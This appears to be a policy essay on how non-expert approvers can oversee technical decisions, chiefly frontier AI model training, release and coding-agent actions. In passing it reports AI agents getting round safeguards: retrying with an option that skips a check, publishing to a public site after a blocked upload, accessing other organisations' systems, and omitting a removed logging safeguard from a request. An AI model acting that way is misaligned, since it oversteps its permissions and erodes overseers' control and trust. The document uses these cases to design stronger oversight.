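Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, objects to calling any software "formally verified" and prefers naming the exact properties that were verified. He argues that readers could once assume a verified system had meaningful properties, because experts had spent years on it and risked their reputations. AI removes that signal by letting people produce proofs with little effort. He also points out that a person can check a bug report more easily than a claim that no bugs exist. An approver can refuse a program after seeing it fail once, but approving it based on a proof requires trusting the statement proved and everything it assumes.

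### Papers that their authors may not understand

Proofs that are easy to produce have created a related problem for scientific conferences, where a committee of researchers approves papers. STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, has changed its rules for 2027. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* states that AI has made it much easier to write papers that solve important open problems without understanding them. People who submit such a paper may be unable to answer basic questions about it, like the National Security Agency staff who could not describe their own phone-records system.

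The committee also worried about having too little time. STOC received about 800 papers in each of the previous two years and expected 1,200 to 1,600 for 2027, or perhaps many more without new rules. It limited each author to five papers and required authors to give their names and make their papers public. Even so, STOC lists 1,665 submissions, or almost 17 for each of the committee's 99 members. The limit may have prevented a larger increase, but it doesn't stop an author from submitting a single paper they don't understand.

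STOC's *Author Video Instructions* require each paper to have a video of 20 to 30 minutes in which at least one author, visible on screen, explains the problem, the result and the main ideas of the proof. Authors may use AI to prepare the slides but not to give the talk. A paper without a video counts as withdrawn. Reviewers may reject a paper solely because the talk is poor, without considering the paper's technical merits.

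This gives reviewers a quicker way to reject a paper than checking a long proof, and authors who must explain their work may try harder to understand it. But the video is evidence about the author, not the proof. An author may explain a correct and important result badly, and a fluent speaker can present a proof that contains a mistake. An author could also memorize an AI-written script, since nobody can interrupt a recording with a question. A short live interview would test understanding better but take more of the reviewers' time. At 25 minutes each, the videos already add up to nearly 700 hours, and reviewers do not have to watch them.

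Reviewers may also use language models to check proofs and find earlier work, but remain responsible for their decisions. The committee describes all these rules as experiments and plans to keep the ones that work. The committee will tell authors its decisions on 1 February 2027, according to STOC's *Call for Papers*.

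## Who would approve the training and release of frontier models

In the United States and the European Union, developers approve their own frontier models, the most advanced AI systems, and no outside committee can reject them. A developer may have to decide whether to train a model, whether to let its own staff and AI agents use it, and whether to release it to customers. Internal use matters more than it once did because companies now use their models to help build the next ones.

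### Who decides inside the companies

The three leading developers all have written safety policies. As these stood in 2025, they gave the decision to the following people:

| Company | Evidence the approver sees | Who decides | Who can overrule a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Staff reports on dangerous capabilities and on safeguards, plus a recommendation from an internal Safety Advisory Group | The chief executive or someone the chief executive picks | The chief executive can reject the group's advice, and the board can reverse the chief executive |
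| Anthropic | Similar staff reports, plus comments from experts inside and outside the company | The chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer | Not specified, though the board has its usual authority over executives |
| Google DeepMind | A safety case, which is a written argument that the risks are acceptably low | An internal governance body | Not specified |

The Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board can halt a release under terms the company agreed to with Delaware's attorney general in October 2025. The committee's chair at the time, Zico Kolter, was a machine learning professor, so he had some relevant skill. Anthropic's policy required the company to share the decision with its board and with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that elects some of the directors. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026.

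These approvers have better access to evidence than almost anyone else who approves technical decisions. They can question the people who trained the model and order another test. Their weakness is that they are also responsible for the company's revenue and competitive position. OpenAI's 2025 policy allowed it to relax its requirements if a competitor released a dangerous system without comparable safeguards, so one company's release could lead another to approve a model it would otherwise have refused. Outside experts test and comment on models at the company's invitation, but they cannot block a release.

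### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers. A company should have controls that monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, and an internal team that checks those controls. An outside auditor should assess whether the controls work, and an independent board committee should receive everyone's reports and make sure the company fixes any problems.

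The controls are also meant to stop models from breaking into computer systems by accident. By then Anthropic had disclosed four cases in which its models accessed other organisations' systems without permission, and Meta and OpenAI had reported incidents of their own.

The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, reports that they agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December. By 31 January 2027, they are to have minimum internal standards for their controls and "will aim" to have a board committee meet to review compliance.

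This scheme doesn't require anyone's approval before a company trains or releases a model. If an auditor finds that the controls don't work, the auditor tells the board committee, and the directors decide what to do. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the pledges are voluntary and set no date by which the auditors must finish, so a company could comply in December just by signing a contract. Trump called the accord morally binding and said that AI firms should police themselves.

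Almost all the technical skill would come from the companies, which employ the safety team and choose and pay the auditor. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads the task force. He is a lawyer who once chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission. He and his colleagues could press a company about a missed deadline, but they would need specialists to judge whether an audit was any good. Trump also plans a ten-person board to oversee AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

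### Amodei's proposals

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants a law that goes much further. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside companies, a speed limit on using AI to improve AI, and wider measures to pace development. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), a response from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, quotes much of the detail.

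A company would assess the risks each time it began to train a frontier model or to use one internally. Government agencies, or testers they license, would then examine the model. Evaluators with roughly an employee's access would work inside the company and check that its safety practices were adequate and were followed as described. Under a defined procedure meant to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions, the government could block a release, a training run or internal use that presented "an unacceptable risk to the public".

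This would be an approval gate, or close to one, with built-in help for the approver. The embedded evaluators are the most promising part because, unlike the FAA's engineers in the 737 MAX case, they would not have to rely on the company's description of its own system.

Anthropic has already begun working with such evaluators. David Karpf, who writes about technology companies, doubts that this achieves much without a law behind it. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he discusses Amodei's comparison between bank supervision and monitoring by METR, a group that evaluates AI models. He argues that bank supervisors are effective because the government can impose serious penalties. Amodei's November proposal would partly address this by giving the government power to block a model, but until Congress passes such a law, the evaluators at Anthropic can only report what they find.

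Anthropic had published a more detailed framework in June. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, the framework would require developers to issue a risk report at least every six months and to hire at least one independent evaluator with no financial ties to them. But the evaluator's fee is a financial tie, and a company would prefer a lenient evaluator. Anthropic therefore proposes a system for rating evaluators and assigning them to companies, to prevent "evaluator shopping". This is a better safeguard than US ethics boards have, since researchers can take a study refused by one board to another.

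The proposed speed limit needs less technical judgement than the rest. For perhaps 60 to 90 days, a company could not use a much more capable new model to improve later ones, and an agency could extend the wait. An official who can't tell whether a model is safe could still check whether the waiting period had ended. But someone would have to decide which models count as much more capable and check that researchers were not using one early.

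Lifland supports the power to block but expects disputes over what is too risky, because the science of assessing risk is immature. His group would rather limit the computing power that companies devote to AI research. An inspector could measure that without deciding whether a particular model is dangerous, although the limit would restrict careful and careless research equally. The group estimates that a 60- to 90-day wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. Anthropic is trying a voluntary 14-day wait and has delayed one large training run by six weeks, but it can end both measures at any time. The group estimates that the training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days.

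### Other plans in Washington

Other proposals would let the US government block AI models or shut them down. In September, Senate negotiators were drafting a bill that would let the government block unsafe models and would override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). A separate bipartisan bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order the shutdown of a system it judged capable of catastrophic harm. Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems* reports that the bill's sponsors cited an incident in which OpenAI models hacked the AI company Hugging Face without anyone intending it. A shutdown order would come after the harm had become possible, so it would be more an emergency measure than a form of approval.

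For now, a voluntary framework lets companies submit models for government testing up to 30 days before release (Goryachev, *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary*, 2026). The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small office in the Commerce Department, is the natural place to run these tests. OpenAI has proposed strengthening CAISI and making it the government's main evaluator of frontier models. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) objects that the duties in this plan have to be carried out in sequence and have prerequisites the plan doesn't state, including some for evaluating severe risks. The objection also applies to Amodei's plan, because Congress can create a power to refuse much faster than it can create reliable tests or experienced testers.

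### The European AI Office

The European Commission's AI Office supervises companies that make general-purpose AI models. This supervision is separate from the AI Act's rules for people who oversee hiring systems and other high-risk uses. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model reaching that threshold, or of learning that it will. The developer must then evaluate the model, reduce serious risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents.

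The developer does not have to wait for the office's approval. A voluntary code of practice, which most leading developers signed in 2025, commits them to send the office a report on each such model, including their argument that it is safe, normally by the time they release it.

The Commission's strongest powers apply after a model is released, and took effect on 2 August 2026. The Commission can demand documents, evaluate the model itself and, if necessary, require the developer to restrict or withdraw it. It can also fine the developer, up to the same general limit that applies to an employer that breaks the rule on competent overseers. A developer can challenge these decisions in the EU's courts but cannot overrule them the way a chief executive can overrule an internal adviser.

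The office can draw on its own specialists, outside experts it appoints to evaluate a model, contractors, and a scientific panel of independent experts who can warn it about a dangerous model. This is the broadest mix in any of the public schemes. But these people still need to hear about problems. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, from the legal research institute LawAI, states that OpenAI did not report an incident in May 2026 involving the software distribution service RubyGems, and has not said whether it reported a breach of an Australian government health portal the following month. LawAI attributes this at least partly to uncertainty about what the law requires companies to report.

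### Hiring people who can judge

A government that wants its own experts has to compete for them with the companies it supervises. In 2025 the European Commission said its AI Office had more than 125 staff, but they included lawyers, economists and policy specialists, and the office has many duties besides testing models. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, had over 100 technical staff and advertised most posts at £65,000 to £145,000 a year. Most American civil servants could earn no more than $195,200. Anthropic was advertising research jobs at more than $300,000, not counting shares, which have since become far more valuable.

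The British government has attracted capable people to its institute anyway, probably because they can work on several companies' models and value the public purpose. But the institute cannot stop a release, and it depends on companies for access. The bodies that can refuse approval, or might gain that power, are mostly not the ones with the most technical skill.

Governments could instead license private testing firms, as Amodei suggests. That would be quicker than building a large agency, and the firms can pay staff more than a ministry can. But the same small group of specialists moves between AI companies, testing firms and government institutes, so an evaluator who hopes to work for Anthropic next year has some reason not to make enemies there.

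### When a clean test result means less

All these approvers would rely heavily on evaluations, in which testers give a model tasks and record what it does. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported, in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, that frontier models are becoming harder to oversee because they increasingly solve difficult problems without writing out their reasoning. Testers have used written reasoning to see why a model acts as it does, and the institute said other methods cannot yet fully replace it.

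For an approver, the result is that the same clean report becomes weaker evidence. Suppose that a share *p* of new models have a dangerous tendency, that the tests catch a share *c* of those models, and that they never fail a safe one. Then

chance that a model is dangerous although it passed = *p*(1 − *c*) / (1 − *pc*).

If one model in ten is dangerous and the tests catch 90% of them, a model that passes has about a 1.1% chance of being dangerous. If the catch rate falls to 50%, the chance rises to 5.3%. An official therefore needs to know the catch rate as well as whether the model passed.

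Testers can estimate how often they would catch a fault by planting one. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model with a hidden aim and asked four teams to find it. Three succeeded. The fourth, which could converse with the model but not inspect its training data or internal workings, did not. Four teams are far too few to give a catch rate, and the model was much weaker than current ones. But the experiment supports Amodei's demand for employee-like access, because a government tester who can only send a model questions has the same limited access as the fourth team.

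### Should officials be able to refuse?

The main argument for government approval is that a company gains from proceeding while much of the risk falls on other people. The companies largely accept this. Amodei (2026) concedes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom. On 2 December, VandeHei and Allen (2026) reported in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all asked for strict limits on the same day. Karpf (2026) observes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was then preparing to go public and was winning the race it wanted to slow. Karpf's point holds even if Amodei is sincere, because a sincere executive still has investors and competitors. Lifland writes that government blocking has "many huge problems" but is still better than trusting companies to weigh the risks of their own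 work.

Opponents fear that the companies would capture the officials. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", as VandeHei and Allen report. This charge usually means that large companies want rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow. Critics of the industry also worry about its influence. In *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, Noah (2026) argues that regulation is necessary but should not be left to Anthropic and OpenAI. Both worries are reasonable when one of the most detailed proposals comes from a company it would regulate. But they are better arguments for changing who writes the rules and picks the evaluators than for leaving the final decision with the companies, which would give them even more control.

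Officials might also block work they do not understand. The public would blame an official who approved a model that caused a disaster, but would probably never hear about a useful model that the official delayed for a year. Officials therefore have good reason to refuse when the evidence is unclear, as it often will be with frontier models. Sacks has called unnecessary regulation the biggest threat to American innovation, according to CGTN (2026). Excessive blocking is a real risk, but not the most likely failure in the United States today, where the president wants companies to police themselves. Such an administration could have the power to block models and rarely use it.

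Amodei wants to limit both dangers by requiring the government to follow a set procedure, and would keep companies liable for harm they cause through carelessness even if they complied with the law. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees about liability but argues that it isn't enough on its own. Liability gives a company a reason to be careful whatever the official decides, but a lawsuit comes too late to prevent a catastrophe. A procedure with written reasons would also let a company challenge a refusal in court. A judge would then have to decide whether the agency had understood the model, while two sets of experts disagreed about it.

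## What the cases share and what an approver who cannot judge should do

The nine cases differ in where the approver's facts come from, who supplies technical help and what happens if the approver gives no answer.

| Case | Who informs the approver | Technical help | Who chooses the helper | Without a decision | Later check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone-tracking warrants | Police or prosecutors | Usually none | The judge, if anyone | No search, except in an emergency | A trial judge, if a defendant objects |
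| US foreign intelligence court | The government | Staff lawyers, sometimes a friend of the court | The court | No new surveillance, except in an emergency | Government audits and reports |
| Research ethics boards | The researchers | Expert members, optional consultants | The board or its institution | The study can't start | Occasional federal inspections |
| Courts with technical advisers | Both sides | Neutral experts, special masters | The judge, sometimes the parties | The case waits | Appeals courts |
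| Aircraft certification | The manufacturer | FAA engineers, company delegates | The manufacturer, now with FAA approval of delegates | The company can't sell the design | Audits, accident investigations |
| EU AI Act | The provider and the system itself | Training and support | The employer | The output normally stands | Regulators, once the duties begin |
| Coding agents | The agent | A classifier or second agent | The AI company | The action waits or the software blocks it | Code review, if the company does it |
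| Assisted-judging experiments | One or two AI systems | Debate or critique | The researchers | Judges usually have to choose | Researchers know the right answer |
| Frontier models | The developer's staff | Safety teams, invited testers | The developer | The company decides alone | The EU's AI Office, promised US auditors |

### Which gates caught problems

Approvers who caught a problem often had information beyond the applicant's description. Beth Jantz had a study of phone towers when she refused the Chicago simulator, and John Bates had a sample of real internet traffic. The ethics boards that refused the invented gel had no such information, but they noticed that the application mentioned documents it did not include. Approvers who missed a problem had mostly accepted what they were told, for example that the alert list held only approved numbers, or that MCAS was an addition to an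 older system.

Expertise made less difference than one might expect. The board that approved the gel included a doctor who performed that kind of surgery, while Jantz never learned which simulator the agents would use. An approver also needs the power to refuse. The Zurich ethics committee saw what was wrong with the Reddit experiment but could only give advice.

This pattern comes from cases that became public. If an approver accepts a false description and nobody finds out, the approval looks like a success.

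Some comparisons between the cases are unreliable. Judges apply law as well as technical judgement, so it may be impossible to tell from a refusal how well the judge understood a device. A programmer may answer a hundred prompts a day, while a small ethics board reviews ten studies a year, so fatigue can explain much more about the programmer's decisions than the board's. In many of the judging experiments, about half the claims are false, whereas real approvers probably see few dangerous requests.

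Even refusals are hard to count consistently. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court reports that it received 637 applications for electronic surveillance or physical searches in 2023–2024. It denied 29 at least in part and substantially modified another 135, together about a quarter of the total. The Attorney General's annual figures omit most such changes because they generally cover only final applications, which the government has usually already revised to match what the judge will accept.

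### What each kind of help leaves undone

| Help or delegation | What it repairs | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Duty on the applicant to disclose | Missing information | The applicant may be wrong, and the approver may not understand the answer |
| Opposing voice | Missing information and some lack of skill | The opponent may lack access to the facts |
| Standing adviser | Lack of skill | The adviser may see only the applicant's file |
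| Second approver | Lapses of attention | Both people may lack the same fact or skill |
| Independent delegate | Lack of skill and time | The delegate may not pass on what they learn |
| Applicant's own staff | Lack of skill, information and time | Staff may not feel free to refuse |
| Software | Lack of time | The software may not see what a command will do or know what the user meant |

A helper is more useful if they can raise a problem without waiting for a question. Under the U.S. Code, a friend of the surveillance court may address only the issues the court has identified. If the judge does not suspect that a filter runs searches, the friend of the court may never discuss it. The same law has a better arrangement for applications that target Americans. A lawyer chosen by the presiding judge must write an analysis of any material weaknesses and recommend approval, refusal, changes or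 conditions. The judge therefore does not have to spot the weakness first, although the lawyer still depends largely on the government's facts.

It also matters who chooses and pays the helper. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested this in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. According to 3ie, an organisation that funds impact evaluations, the trial covered 473 plants. For 233 of them, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had independent agencies recheck some of their reports. In the second year, these auditors could also earn a bonus for accuracy.

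Under the old system, auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were typically higher. The new system made the reports more accurate, and the factories then reduced their pollution. This is good evidence against letting AI companies choose and pay their own auditors, but the researchers changed several things at once, so random assignment alone might have achieved less. The rechecks also worked because a second person could measure the same chimney, whereas an auditor's opinion of an AI model is much harder to check.

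Software can also have too little information. Anthropic had Apollo Research, an AI safety company, insert attacks into records of real coding sessions to test Claude Code's classifier. Anthropic then improved the classifier, mainly by giving it more facts, such as whether a code repository is public. The share of attacks it missed fell from 12% to 7%, but Anthropic had seen some of these attacks while making the changes. On a set Anthropic had not seen, the improved classifier caught about half of the attacks it had missed before and missed about 2% of those it had caught before. More facts do not establish what the user meant to allow, which is the weakness Ji and colleagues tested.

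### If the approver does not answer

The right default depends on what a mistake costs in each direction. Suppose that nobody examines the unanswered requests and a share *h* of them are harmful. Each harmful request costs *H* if it goes ahead, and each acceptable one costs *D* if the default blocks it. Refusal is the cheaper default if

*hH* > (1 − *h*)*D*.

If 2% of requests are harmful, refusal is better whenever the harm would be more than 49 times as bad as the delay. Losing a customer database would easily be that bad, unlike misplacing a temporary file. Applicants may also send worse requests once they learn that an approver's silence lets them through, which is a further reason to refuse that the calculation leaves out.

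The FDA's 30-day rule for drug trials seems to conflict with this reasoning, because a trial can injure people and yet may begin if the agency says nothing. But several other protections remain:

- An ethics board must also approve the trial, as Advarra's *How the IND 30-day Hold Impacts Clinical Trial Activities* explains.
- The Code of Federal Regulations requires the FDA's written permission for trials that would enrol people without their informed consent.
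- The FDA can stop a trial with an order called a clinical hold.

When FDA was writing its rules on holds, one commenter asked that a hold not take effect until the company had used up its appeals, unless participants' safety or rights were at stake. The agency replied in *New drug, antibiotic, and biologic drug product regulations* that its procedures had to suit a system that gives reviewers little time. Approval by silence is therefore easier to defend if another approver must still say yes, the approver who stayed silent can intervene quickly, and the most sensitive requests need an explicit answer.

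Deadlines can affect decisions even when silence does not count as approval. Since 1992 the FDA has had target dates for deciding whether companies may sell new drugs. From 1993 to 2004, a drug was 3.4 times as likely to win approval in the two months before its deadline as at any other time in the review, according to Harvard Magazine's *Prescription for Error?* (2008). *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) found that drugs approved just before a deadline went on to have more withdrawals, severe safety warnings and safety alerts.

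The FDA had disputed an earlier version of this finding. CTV News' *FDA deadlines may impact drug safety* reports that the agency's figures showed somewhat more withdrawals among these drugs, but not enough to be statistically significant. The researchers rechecked their figures and stood by them. Drugs with doubtful evidence may also take longer to review, which would put more of them near the deadline. Carpenter and colleagues tried to allow for such differences by comparing similar drugs. They accept that deadlines could do more good than harm by speeding up decisions. The risk is probably greater where a missed deadline means approval, because a reviewer who needs another week has to either refuse the request or let it through.

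Emergency rules let the applicant act first and seek approval afterwards. Under the U.S. Code (2021), the Attorney General can start foreign intelligence surveillance without an order in an emergency if the facts would justify one. The Attorney General must tell a judge at the time and apply within seven days. The surveillance has to stop if the judge refuses or the seven days run out. If no order follows, the government can't use the results in any trial or hearing. It also can't use what it learned about Americans unless they consent or the Attorney General approves the use when someone's life or safety is at risk. For pen registers, the U.S. Code's *Pen Registers and Trap and Trace Devices* (2024) gives officers 48 hours to get an order.

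These rules discourage applicants from claiming an emergency on weak grounds, but they can't undo the surveillance. Acting before approval therefore suits steps that prevent harm and are easy to reverse, such as pausing a program. It would be a poor rule for publishing an AI model, because anyone could then copy it.

Renewals also need a default, because the activity is already under way. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* explains that companies must still hand over data under the last Section 702 certification, although the law has lapsed. This avoids a sudden stop but keeps an old approval in force after doubts have emerged, so a fixed end date is essential.

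### Approving part of a request or passing it on

Conditional approval is better than a plain yes or no when the approver can't judge the whole request but can judge a smaller one, or can limit the damage. Reggie Walton did this when he let the phone-records programme continue but required the court's approval for each search. The approver also needs evidence that the applicant is keeping to the condition. The pen register law is a useful model. An agency that installs its own device on a data network must record who installed it, its settings, every time someone used it and what it collected. The device must make this record automatically if it can, and the agency must give it to the court within 30 days of the order's end.

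Escalation helps if the next person has more skill or better access to the facts. Sending a request to a senior manager who reads the same summary only passes the problem to someone else. Escalation also doesn't help if nobody has the missing information yet, as when nobody at the National Security Agency understood its whole system. The approver then has to order a test or refuse.

If the harm would be permanent and nobody can assess the risk, the approver should refuse outright, because conditions on later use would come too late to prevent the harm.

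### How to stop approver shopping

An applicant who can choose among approvers, or ask again until one agrees, can get around an approval requirement without deceiving anyone. The US foreign intelligence court has the strictest protections against this of the nine cases. After one judge denies an application, no other single judge may hear it. The judge must give written reasons, and the government can appeal to a higher court. Each application must also list earlier applications involving the same people or places and the action taken on each. Court staff do not reveal which judge will be on duty in a given week until close of business the Friday before, after the deadline for draft applications has passed.

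These rules may have a gap. The government can withdraw a draft after learning that a judge will refuse it, and it is unclear whether a withdrawn draft counts as a denied application. The court's staff lawyers would probably recognise the draft if the government resubmitted it, but the law does not appear to bar another judge from considering it.

Research ethics boards have no equivalent federal rule. Before the FDA dropped its disclosure plan, it received 55 comments, most from people with little or no first-hand knowledge of shopping. This was weak evidence that shopping was rare, because a board that doesn't hear about an earlier refusal can't know that an applicant has shopped. The commenters argued more convincingly that sharing every decision among boards could delay trials at many sites.

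AI agents can repeat and reword requests much faster than people can. If an approver catches a bad request 90% of the time and judges each new wording independently, an agent that tries ten wordings has about a 65% chance of getting at least one approval (1 − 0.9¹⁰).

An agent may also look for another way to complete a task without intending to deceive anyone. In one incident at Anthropic, an upload to an internal drive failed and the agent tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site. In another example from Anthropic, a safety check stopped an agent from installing software on a live system, and the agent tried again with an option that skips the check. The classifier blocked both attempts. A refusal should therefore cover the effect of a request, not just its wording. All approvers should be able to see earlier refusals, and a revised request should go back to the same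 approver with the changes marked, or to someone more skilled.

### Measuring the catch rate with planted requests

Many airports routinely test whether their baggage screeners notice dangerous items. Software inserts an image of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray of a passenger's real bag. If the screener presses the alarm button, the system immediately reveals whether the item was planted. EU rules require extra training for screeners whose catch rate falls below a set level.

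*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, by Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, analysed 1,199,838 of these tests, which 728 screeners at a European airport took over four years. The software planted an item in 2.9% of bags. To find out how many tests it takes to distinguish good screeners from poor ones, the researchers used a reliability score, the share of the variation between screeners' results that reflects real differences and not chance.

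About 100 tests per person gave a reliability of 0.7, provided that the images were hard enough for screeners to miss more than 10% on average. For a longer test, the researchers use the formula

new reliability = *kr* / [1 + (*k* − 1)*r*],

where *r* is the original reliability and *k* is how many times longer the test becomes. Starting from 0.7 with 100 tests, a reliability of 0.8 takes about 171 tests and 0.9 takes about 386. The paper recommends at least 0.8, and ideally more than 0.9, if a low score has consequences for the person. At one planted item in 34 bags, 386 tests require more than 13,000 bags.

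The researchers also compared the scores with nearly 1,200 secret tests in which people tried to carry real prohibited items past the screeners. Screeners who did better on planted images also tended to do better on these tests. This is reassuring because screeners in an earlier study thought about a third of the planted images looked unrealistic.

Planted threats alone do not measure how often screeners reject harmless bags. Some systems show complete stored images, which can include harmless bags, so they can measure both false refusals and missed threats. The tests may also improve screeners' performance by showing them dangerous items more often.

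This method suits coding agents. A programmer who answers 100 prompts a day, with one in 34 planted, would complete 100 tests in about 34 working days. The software would have to prevent planted commands from running when approved. An ethics board that reviews ten studies a year could never take enough tests to get a useful score of its own. Sending the same flawed application to many boards would instead measure how often boards in general catch the flaw.

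### Worked example: changing a training system

Suppose a company that trains its own AI models has named its operations manager, who cannot read code, to approve changes to the training system. An AI agent reports that 40 training jobs keep stalling and asks to replace the program that feeds them data. The procedure below combines safeguards from the nine cases. It would take hours, so it suits a few important changes rather than every command.

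1. The software holds the request, and no answer within one working day counts as a refusal. The record contains the exact code, the agent's stated reason, the person who gave it the task and any earlier refusals of similar changes.

2. The manager checks who wants the change, which jobs it affects, how the company could undo it and whether it weakens a safeguard. The manager writes down the answers. The decision must be no if the agent has guessed which jobs to change, if the owner of a job has not agreed, or if the change turns off monitoring or another approval gate. These failures do occur. An agent that a user had told to "cancel my job" picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. Another agent at Anthropic tried to stop processes across about 2,000 groups of running programs, and its queued deletions would have ended training jobs on hundreds of processors.

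3. An engineer from outside the project tests the change on an isolated copy of the system and records every effect. In this example, the new program fixes the stalls but also stops logging which data each job has used. The agent did not mention this. The manager must refuse, because the change removes a safeguard and the description was incomplete. The record includes the test report and the reason for refusal.

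4. The agent restores the logging and applies again. The software links the new request to the refused one and sends it to the same manager and engineer with the differences marked. The engineer repeats the test, and this time the effects match the description.

5. The engineer then reads the code, because a short test could miss a fault that gradually changes what the models learn. The record states what the engineer inspected, how long it took and what remains uncertain. An engineer who can't explain the change without relying on the agent's account must pass it to a named specialist. If the specialist can't explain it either, the answer must be no, and the manager may not overrule them. The manager can still refuse a change that the engineer supports.

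6. The manager approves this exact version for one job for 24 hours, after the engineer has saved a copy of the job that the agent can't alter. If nobody can restore the job from that copy, the answer is no. The software brings back the old program if the job stalls, the data log has gaps or the 24 hours end without a renewal. Any edit to the code cancels the approval. The software keeps a log of all this where the agent can't change it.

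7. The next day, the engineer compares the result with the agent's prediction and adds the comparison to the record. If they differ in a way nobody can explain, the manager must refuse to extend the change. If they match, the manager can approve it for a few more jobs, again with an end date.

The manager still depends on the engineer for the technical judgement, so the company should let someone outside the project choose the engineer and should protect an engineer who says no. It can also plant faulty changes among the real ones to find out how many the two of them catch.

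If a job starts to damage other systems while the request is waiting, the agent may pause that job and must tell the manager at once. The agent still needs approval to install the new program.
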